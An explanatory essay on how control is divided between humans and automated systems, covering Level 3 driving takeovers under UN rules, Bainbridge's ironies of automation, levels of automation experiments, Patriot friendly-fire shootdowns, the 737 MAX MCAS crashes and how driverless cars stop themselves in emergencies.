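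A takeover begins when the car detects that it is reaching a limit. When the limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, early enough to stop completely before that point if the driver does nothing. For limits that arise on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, and for faults in the system itself, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

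| Time after the request | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| At once | Shows a visual signal, with a sound, a vibration or both. Cuts off films and other distractions on its own screens. Keeps driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent and adds a vibration or jolt the driver can feel. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop if the driver has not taken over. |
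| During the stop | Switches on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². |

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. Holding the wheel is enough on its own if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. By then, the car should have turned on anything the driver needs, such as lights, wipers or the demister. It may then reduce its steering support gradually, a little like the haptic help that smoothed takeovers in the simulator.

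If nobody responds, the car heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Once it has stopped, it switches the system off and stays there until someone drives it away. The driver can't use the system again until they next start the car. Throughout, a recorder stores data on the exchanges between driver and system, which helps establish afterwards who was in control.

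The distances involved are considerable. If a car travelling at *v* metres per second keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers

*d* = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

metres before it stops. At 60 km/h that comes to about 200 metres. At 130 km/h it comes to about 524 metres, of which 361 pass before the car starts braking. So on a fast motorway, the request for a planned exit has to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

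If a lorry's load falls onto the road only 80 metres ahead, the driver has no time to take over, so the car must deal with such cases itself. When braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the obstacle where that is safe. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and may suppress driver input that would cause a collision.

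The regulation is quite specific about another vehicle cutting in. If the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision exceeds

*v*<sub>rel</sub> / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the margin needed to lose that difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds amounts to an allowance for reacting. With a difference of 36 km/h, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. Hardly any driver looking up from a film could manage that.

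Legal Level 3 is therefore a mixture in which the driver takes over when the car can foresee a limit, and the car handles the last few seconds. This answers Abbink's complaint that drivers have only a second or two to recover, as long as the car recognizes its limits. The regulation requires it to recognize every situation that needs a handover, but this is much harder to test than to write down. If a sensor mistakes a stationary lorry for open road, it triggers neither a handover request nor braking.

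### Fewer cars and newer rules

Mercedes-Benz announced in 2021 that it was the first to get a Level 3 system certified. The system worked on specific stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver 10 seconds' notice to take over, during which, under the regulation, the car would travel at most 167 metres. Five years later, according to S&P Global, both Mercedes-Benz and BMW were retreating from Level 3. Meanwhile, supervised automation has become common. *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China this year have combined driver assistance.

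The UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027.

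The package includes a global technical regulation and a separate UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the final draft. In *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official explains that the rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

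The new rules keep the takeover. A working paper from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes, still provides for one class of system to transfer control to a "fallback user", for example when a police officer gives the car instructions. Regulation 157 also remains, but under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), it would stop applying to lane-keeping systems that already have approval under the new regulation. Manufacturers may have more freedom over how to arrange a handover, but also have to do more to show that their drivers can cope with it.

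### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic reason to doubt that people can take over on request comes from Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who was writing mainly about industrial plants. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the hardest part of the job, which is whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, including what to do when the automation fails. Bainbridge called this an irony, meaning that circumstances produce the opposite of what one would expect.

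The operator also has to take over with less practice, at a time when the process is going wrong and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Timing and judgment of force fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. If the readings then look strange, the operator has trouble telling whether the fault or their own clumsy correction is responsible.

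Besides general skill, the operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once has to decide on minimal information. Drivers have less to absorb than plant operators, but Regulation 157 guarantees them only 10 seconds. They can also pass its test of attentiveness at the moment of takeover by looking in the right direction.

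Bainbridge's best-known point concerns monitoring. She cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research and wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also can't check each decision as it happens if the computer was installed because it decides faster and more accurately than a person. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

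People also dislike this work. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

How much of this applies to cars depends on the level of automation. The half-hour limit is a serious problem at Level 2, where the driver has to watch for failures that may be hundreds of kilometres apart. More happens on a road than on a quiet instrument panel, but most of it gives no hint that the software is about to fail. At Level 3 the limit matters less, because the driver doesn't have to watch at all. Lack of practice is also less of a problem than in Bainbridge's plants, at least while these systems work only on motorways and people still drive themselves everywhere else. But Level 3 drivers don't get practice at taking over, especially in bad conditions.

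As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. Private drivers seldom get any training, but this may change somewhat in China, where planned national standards for Levels 3 and 4 will strengthen requirements for user training and information, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

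In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge also explained when handing over to a person makes sense, so De Winter undersells the paper by reading it as a doomsday scenario that events have overtaken. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought it should be automatic. Where the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can take charge. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

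Regulation 157 fits this advice fairly well, since the car handles sudden dangers and stops when nobody responds. But the ten seconds the driver has to respond are awkward, because they are too long for a reflex and much shorter than the minutes Bainbridge had in mind. Stopping in a live motorway lane is also more dangerous than shutting down a pump.

Later authors have found that her problem persists. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and further automation, can also make a problem worse.

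### Watching the driver

Supporters of traded control answer the monitoring problem by proposing that the car watch the driver. Several models already use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road, and sound a warning if not. Some evidence suggests this can work. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which automated driving sometimes improved situation awareness when drivers had a reason to stay attentive. They could probably use the capacity they saved on steering to look around. On this view, inattention depends partly on motivation, which alerts can influence.

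Regulation 157 makes driver monitoring compulsory, but sets a fairly low standard while the car is driving itself. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It also issues a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt.

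If a driver fell asleep just after passing the check, a car that used the full allowances would drive for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request, and at least another 10 before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would cover almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. That is tolerable only because the car is supposed to drive competently the whole time. The check tests whether somebody is awake to receive a request, so a driver engrossed in a film can pass it.

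A Level 2 car needs much more from its driver, and the record there is less encouraging. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2017 on one of the first fatal crashes of a partly automated car, which drove into the side of a truck. The driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to put his hands on the wheel. Investigators of later fatal crashes, including one involving an Uber test vehicle, again named distraction and overreliance as key causes. De Winter points out that the investigators also found other causes, including a truck driver who failed to give way and a damaged crash barrier. This is fair, but part of an attentive driver's job is to make up for other people's mistakes.

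Abbink also cites the nearly 400 crashes involving driver assistance or automation that carmakers reported to US regulators between July 2021 and May 2022. The total is weak evidence about safety without the distance driven or a comparison with manual driving. In a 2022 study by Kim and others, which is more relevant to attention, drivers felt comfortable doing other things while using systems such as adaptive cruise control, even though participants had experienced safety-critical events with them.

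Reliable automation can make drivers respond later when they need to take over. In an experiment by Radlmayr and others, drivers braked later in a takeover situation when the automation had been 100% reliable than when it had been 50% reliable or they had been driving manually. They may have assumed that the car would deal with the problem, as it always had. A camera that tracks where drivers are looking could miss this, because a driver can make that assumption while watching the road. The log in Bainbridge's plants had a similar limit, since it showed only that someone had written down the number.

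## The case for intermediate and adjustable levels of automation

A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver understands what is happening there. Mica Endsley and David Kaber, two engineers who study how people work with automated systems, wanted the computer to reduce people's effort but leave them enough thinking to do that they would stay attentive.

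In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley share Bainbridge's objection to automating whatever technology allows and leaving the rest to people. They would divide a task according to what the person and the computer can each do, both in normal operation and during failures. They also think people are poorly suited to watching a computer and agreeing or disagreeing with it, so a useful intermediate level has to give the person more to do than approve the computer's decisions.

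### Ten ways to divide a task

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Depending on the condition, people decided alone, received advice, approved the program's choice, could veto its choice, or left everything to it. When the program failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They had noticed the relevant information but understood it less well. The loss was smaller for people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the change from solving a problem to watching a program solve it.

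*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested more levels. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for any that reached the deadline. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Endsley and Kaber split the work into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned these four functions to the person, the computer or both in ten ways.

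Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the task.

In normal operation, the students dealt with the most boxes at two fairly low levels of automation, where they chose the targets and the computer only helped carry out their choices. When the automation failed, students at the level where they picked targets one at a time recovered better than those at the level where they lined up several for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think that lining up targets drew the students' attention to what they would do next and so slowed their response to the failure.

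*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also reports that performance was significantly worse when people and computers generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suspect the students were overloaded, because they had to consider the computer's suggestions as well as their own while the boxes kept moving. Having a computer offer suggestions and a person decide is probably the most obvious intermediate level of automation, but here the suggestions seem to have taken more time than they saved.

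The awareness results don't fit the theory well either. Students understood the state of the task best when they did not have to select the strategy alone. This included full automation, under which they understood it better than when they did everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students being less busy and having more time to look. That is plausible for a ten-minute trial, which is too short for students to get bored. Three failures in ten minutes also taught the students to expect trouble, whereas a real supervisor may go months without a failure. If Endsley and Kaber divided the trials evenly, each of the ten levels had only six trials with failures.

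In *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) used a more realistic task, in which people remotely operated a simulated robot. Higher levels of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped better with failures after working at lower levels. Together, the three experiments support using a computer to help carry out decisions, as long as the person still makes them one at a time and stays involved in the action. This conclusion is narrower than a general preference for intermediate levels of automation.

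### Drilling holes without a hurry

Some of the best current evidence for an intermediate level of automation comes from construction robots. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot that installs brackets on the outside of buildings and tested it on a mock wall in a laboratory. Ten beginners operated it through a virtual-reality headset. In one mode, they steered the arms throughout. In the semi-autonomous mode, they did the coarser work, such as choosing where to drill and bringing the drill near the spot, and the robot then aligned the drill precisely and drilled. In a third mode, the robot ran a fixed program without human help.

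Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials for each entry in this table, which gives the share that succeeded.

| Task | Person steers | Semi-autonomous | Robot alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drilling | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |
| Drilling, view 25% blocked | not tested | 81% | 91% |
| Drilling, view 50% blocked | not tested | 77% | 56% |
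| Drilling, view 75% blocked | not tested | 73% | 33% |

In good conditions, the robot did best without help. When something blocked much of its view or another object kept moving through the workspace, the semi-autonomous mode was more reliable because operators could reinterpret the scene and retry. On these figures, the semi-autonomous mode would successfully drill more holes than the robot alone if more than about a quarter of the holes were 75% blocked and the rest were clear.

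The operators also found it much easier than steering. Their average workload score for drilling fell from 61.7 to 32.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The very low success rates for steering are weak evidence of how skilled operators would perform, though, because these operators had only a short familiarization session and three practice trials per task.

Chen and colleagues also varied how much of the drilling the person did. When the person chose the target and brought the drill near it, 88% of trials succeeded. When the person took over the fine alignment as well, success fell to 72%, and the average error in the drill's angle rose from 3 to about 12 degrees. A middle level of automation worked well here when the person did the subtasks people are good at, so which subtasks each side has is a better guide to performance than how many.

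Traded control might do even better on this job if the robot tried first and called a person only after failing. With the view 75% blocked, the robot would succeed 33% of the time and the person would succeed on 73% of the rest, for a total of about 82%. This assumes that the robot notices its failures, that a failed attempt leaves the wall usable, that the holes it fails on are no harder than average for the person, and that there is time for a second attempt. The operators had up to five minutes per trial.

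### Letting the level change

A fixed, intermediate level of automation gives a person the same share of the work on a quiet night as in a crisis. Adaptive automation changes that share while the system is running. Drivers already do this manually when they switch cruise control and lane-keeping on and off during a journey. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, propose that a car could adjust its own level of automation to suit the driver's state and the surroundings.

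A system that adjusts its own level of automation needs a trigger. The simplest is an event, such as an engine fault or a sudden rise in traffic, but the same event may overwhelm one operator and hardly affect another. The system can instead monitor the operator's own performance and step in when they slow down or make mistakes, although by then the help may be late. Physiological signals such as brain activity or heart rate may reveal overload earlier, but they also vary for reasons unrelated to the task. A model can also predict workload from the operator's current tasks, for instance from the number of aircraft a controller is handling, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong for a particular operator.

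Whichever trigger a designer chooses, switching at a single threshold causes trouble. Suppose a system estimates workload on a scale of 0 to 100 and takes over part of the job when the estimate passes 70. An operator at 75 gets help, and the estimate falls to 55. If the system withdraws its help below 70, the operator goes straight back to 75 and the system takes over again. To prevent this, help has to stop at a lower estimate than the one at which it starts, and the gap must be larger than the relief that the help itself provides:

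*W*<sub>on</sub> − *W*<sub>off</sub> > Δ

Here Δ is the drop in workload due to the automation, which is 20 points in the example. If help starts at 70 and stops at 45, the operator at 55 keeps it until the job would score below 65 without help. In practice the gap needs some extra width because the estimates fluctuate, but too wide a gap can leave the person with little to do. If help stopped only at 20, the system would keep doing the work until the unaided score fell below 40.

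Each switch between levels of automation is also a handover. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) mentions an experiment in which automation changed modes so often, or with so little apparent reason, that people wondered whether it was broken.

### Who orders the change

In *adaptive* automation the machine changes the level of automation, while in *adaptable* automation the person does. Adaptable systems avoid surprises, but an overloaded person has to notice the overload and take time to ask for help. Many designs compromise by letting the machine propose or make a change that the person can immediately overrule.

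Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and others in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could choose the level of automation themselves. When the system changed the level based on their performance, their workload, fatigue and anxiety sometimes rose, possibly because a system that takes over after each mistake may feel like a reprimand, and the operator may have been about to correct the mistake anyway.

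A harder question is whether control should move towards or away from the person in an emergency. Johnson favours event triggers for faults partly because they put a person in charge of critical decisions. A trigger based on workload would instead take work away from the person, since workload peaks in an emergency. Both are forms of adaptive automation, and if a designer installs both without deciding which has priority, they could conflict during an emergency.

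In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004), Kaber and Endsley combined different levels of automation with periods of manual control, and gave people a second monitoring task alongside the main one. Performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation, and was best at a low level. Intermediate levels improved awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. People did the second task better when automation ran for more of the time, presumably because they had attention to spare. The switching followed preset cycles, so the experiment could not show whether a system can recognize when someone needs help.

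Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025 is more favourable to adaptive automation. It measures effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be combined. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, reduced workload by about 0.50, and improved safety and failure handling by about 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 58% of the time.

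That benefit is modest, and its baseline is unclear because Johnson compared adaptive systems with both fixed automation and manual control. An advantage over manual control doesn't show that it helps to keep changing the level of automation. The adaptive group also included systems that people adjusted themselves. Most experiments measured safety through substitutes for accidents, such as awareness scores and responses to simulated failures. Triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, and triggers based on performance gave the smallest. None of the experiments measured whether people kept their manual skills over the long term.

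### Consent and veto when seconds count

The drilling operators had time to stop and think, but many emergencies don't allow that. In those emergencies, it matters whether the computer waits for consent (Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or acts unless someone vetoes it (Level 6).

In an invented case, a computer detects an incoming threat and recommends a response. The threat will arrive in 6 seconds. The operator has 5 seconds to veto the response but needs 8 to notice the message, check the evidence and decide.

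| Seconds after the message | With consent | With a veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Computer asks for approval | Computer announces its action |
| 2 | Operator begins checking | Operator begins checking |
| 5 | Computer is still waiting | Computer acts |
| 6 | Threat arrives, with no response | Response has already begun |
| 8 | Operator decides, too late to respond | Operator decides, too late to object |

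Lengthening the veto window to 8 seconds would not help, because the computer has to act before the threat arrives. A veto therefore never gives a person more time to judge than consent does, unless someone can still cancel the action after it has begun. The only difference is that if the person has not responded when time runs out, the computer acts under a veto system but not under a consent system. The veto system then gives the better result if the threat is real, and the consent system does if the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat.

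An operator can also approve the action within 5 seconds without checking it. The consent system then acts in time, but without the operator's judgment.

### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot is an adaptable system because its crew can switch between the modes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

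*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting a computer fire at anything suspicious was reasonable in a nuclear attack, but Patriot had to work in lower and more crowded airspace, where it was much easier to misidentify an aircraft.

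When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was to avoid automatic mode. This changed during the 1991 Gulf War, because defending against Iraqi ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for an operator to authorize each step. The Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper about relying on automatic mode, but he says it made no difference. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

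In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the unit fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted another check before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, in effect improvising a consent mode in which nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The weakness was that someone could order a launcher made ready only as preparation, and the computer could then fire it automatically.

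This is what happened with the F-18. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the units below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because they were in that mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile that the radar had reported but found the F-18 instead, and the missile destroyed it.

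A rule that sets the level of automation by the type of target will fail if the computer gets the type wrong. If the Army had required consent for firing on aircraft and allowed automatic fire only against missiles, the system could still have fired automatically in both incidents, because it had classified each aircraft as a missile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch, while that was still possible. Hawley regards this as hindsight. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he blames the Army for trusting the system naively and failing to prepare people to supervise it. He also criticizes the design of automatic mode, which was close to all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence the computer's decision before it fired.

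*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that the boards of inquiry criticized training built on "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews learned to match a signal to a response but got little practice at deciding whether the signal made sense. Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, detailed feedback and enough time to build expertise, partly because skilled operators can regain situation awareness faster after losing it. In the invented timeline, such training would shorten the operator's 8 seconds.

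It may not shorten them enough. By 2017 Hawley had concluded that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Two shootdowns can't prove a claim that broad, but his warning in 1992 makes his diagnosis harder to dismiss as hindsight. The Army has since added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's identifications, though Hawley says it has not made the training substantially longer.

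After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept.

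## The case for machines that handle their own emergencies

The fourth position on dividing control is based on the shortage of time that Patriot crews faced. On this view, designers should assume that no human will respond in the first seconds of an emergency, so the machine has to reach safety by itself. People can still help later, once they have time to think.

Bainbridge wanted machines to handle failures that develop within seconds, and Regulation 157 requires automated vehicles to handle some emergencies themselves. A Level 4 vehicle must handle all of its own emergencies, because the driving seat may be empty. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, aims to handle faults "without relying on a human driver to take back control".

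### How a driverless car brings itself to a stop

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the car to that condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for starting one, including a power failure, a lost radio link, flash ice and passengers who interfere. They stress that "minimal" means only the lowest risk achievable at the time, which may still be too high.

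One common reason is that the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California regulators, its cars' domain includes freeways, all speed limits, rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice. A car that meets conditions outside its domain should be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

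The best manoeuvre depends on how much of the car still works. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) ranks the options from a detour to a comfortable stop to an emergency stop. A car that can only make an emergency stop has lost too much function to plan a manoeuvre, so it brakes blindly and as hard as it can.

The computer that plans an emergency stop may itself fail, so engineers have the car repeatedly plan a stop while everything still works. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) describes a design called Safe Halt, in which the normal driving software keeps producing an emergency path and a maximum speed for each point along it. A separate system combines these with a list of obstacles to plan a stop that avoids a collision. A selector then determines whether the steering and brakes follow the normal plan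 or the emergency one.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) describes how a car can make an emergency stop after losing all its electronic systems at once. While those systems still work, the car regularly adjusts a valve so that the pressure behind it would produce a stop suited to the current situation without any electronics.

A plan made in advance can't respond to what other people do next. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision if others on the road don't behave as the planner assumed. One way to reduce this risk is to carry a second computer that can do all the driving. Waymo's cars have long had backup steering and braking, and a backup computer that brings the car to a stop if the main one fails. Fox News reports that in Waymo's newest system, two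 computers can run the full workload in parallel, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. The car may then be able to continue to a better stopping place.

### Taking control away from the person

Several older systems also act without waiting for anyone, and in most of them control passes from the person to the machine in an emergency. The most familiar is automatic emergency braking. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 15 metres from a stationary one and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs about 12 metres to stop. A system that starts braking after 0.2 seconds travels about 3 metres first and just avoids a crash. A driver who needs one second to react covers 14 metres before braking and hits the other car at about 48 km/h.

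In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for American cars with and without such systems. A collision warning alone cut the rate at which cars hit the one ahead by 27%, while a warning with automatic braking cut it by 50%. People who paid for these options may already have been more careful drivers, but that should apply to both groups. Much of the difference probably comes from no longer depending on the driver to brake.

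The US Air Force began fitting a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The computer predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain and calculates whether the aircraft could still escape with a standard manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about 5 g. Just before it would be too late, the computer takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

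The system is designed to act only at the last moment, so an alert pilot will already have pulled up and never notice it. It is mostly for pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. On a 2016 training flight, a student passed out in a hard turn and the F-16 dived. The instructor could only shout "recover" over the radio, but the system pulled the plane out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

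A nuclear reactor's protection system works in much the same way, although it has more time to respond. A typical pressurized-water reactor measures each critical quantity, such as coolant pressure, through four separate channels, and shuts down if the readings from any two channels pass a limit. To shut the reactor down, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core within a few seconds, as they also would in a power cut.

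The two-out-of-four rule guards against errors in both directions. If each channel has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,700. If each channel instead has a 1% chance of missing a real danger, at least three must miss it to prevent a shutdown, and the chance of that is about 1 in 250,000.

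German designers go further with a "30-minute rule", which requires a plant to handle design-basis accidents for the first half hour without needing operator action. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports this rule. When the feedwater pumps failed, the reactor shut itself down within about eight seconds, and emergency pumps later began injecting cooling water. But a valve had stuck open, and the operators thought the system was too full because the water-level reading was misleading. They cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

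Small aircraft have had emergency autoland systems since 2020. A passenger can start Garmin's version by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, reports the emergency to air traffic control, lands and brakes. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine King Air B200 near Denver.

The first reports said that the pilot was incapacitated, but a later correction in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* says that the crew had made a conscious decision. According to the operator's account in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet with two pilots and no passengers on board. The pilots put on oxygen masks, an emergency descent mode came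 on automatically, and they let autoland continue. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that they preferred to monitor the system because the flying conditions were complex.

Nobody was hurt, which shows that the machinery works. But the pilots could have taken over if it had gone wrong, and autoland is mainly meant to save an aircraft that nobody on board can fly. It has not yet done that in real life.

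### One bad sensor on the 737 MAX

An automatic system can do the wrong thing if the reading that triggers it is wrong. Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail at about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees, to push the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the reading was still too high, it started again five seconds after they released the switches.

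On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a failed sensor read about 75 degrees, and 157 people died.

Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moves the tail by 1.1 degrees in that time, but in ten seconds it can move it the full 2.5 degrees. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. The accident crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, all caused by the same bad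 sensor.

So the accidents are evidence against giving a machine power over an aircraft based on one sensor, but they also support the fourth position's main premise. Boeing relied on a fast human response to make its automation safe, and the response did not come in time.

The override was also less effective than it seemed. After the first accident, Boeing reminded pilots that they could cut off the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew did this, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the hand wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

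### When stopping is dangerous

Braking, pulling up and dropping the control rods are almost always the right response to the dangers they address. A driverless car has no single response that is so reliably right, because the safest place to stop depends on where the car is and who is nearby.

In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports that Cruise lost its California permits, partly because it was not open with investigators about the dragging. Pulling out of traffic is usually better than staying in a lane, but here a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk injured the pedestrian.

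Staying put can be just as bad. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, one reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. In November 2026, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Waymo stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed off the tracks through a barrier.

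A power outage in San Francisco caused Waymos to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. A Stanford CIS commentary cites this to argue that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that not every halt qualifies. On that view, a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

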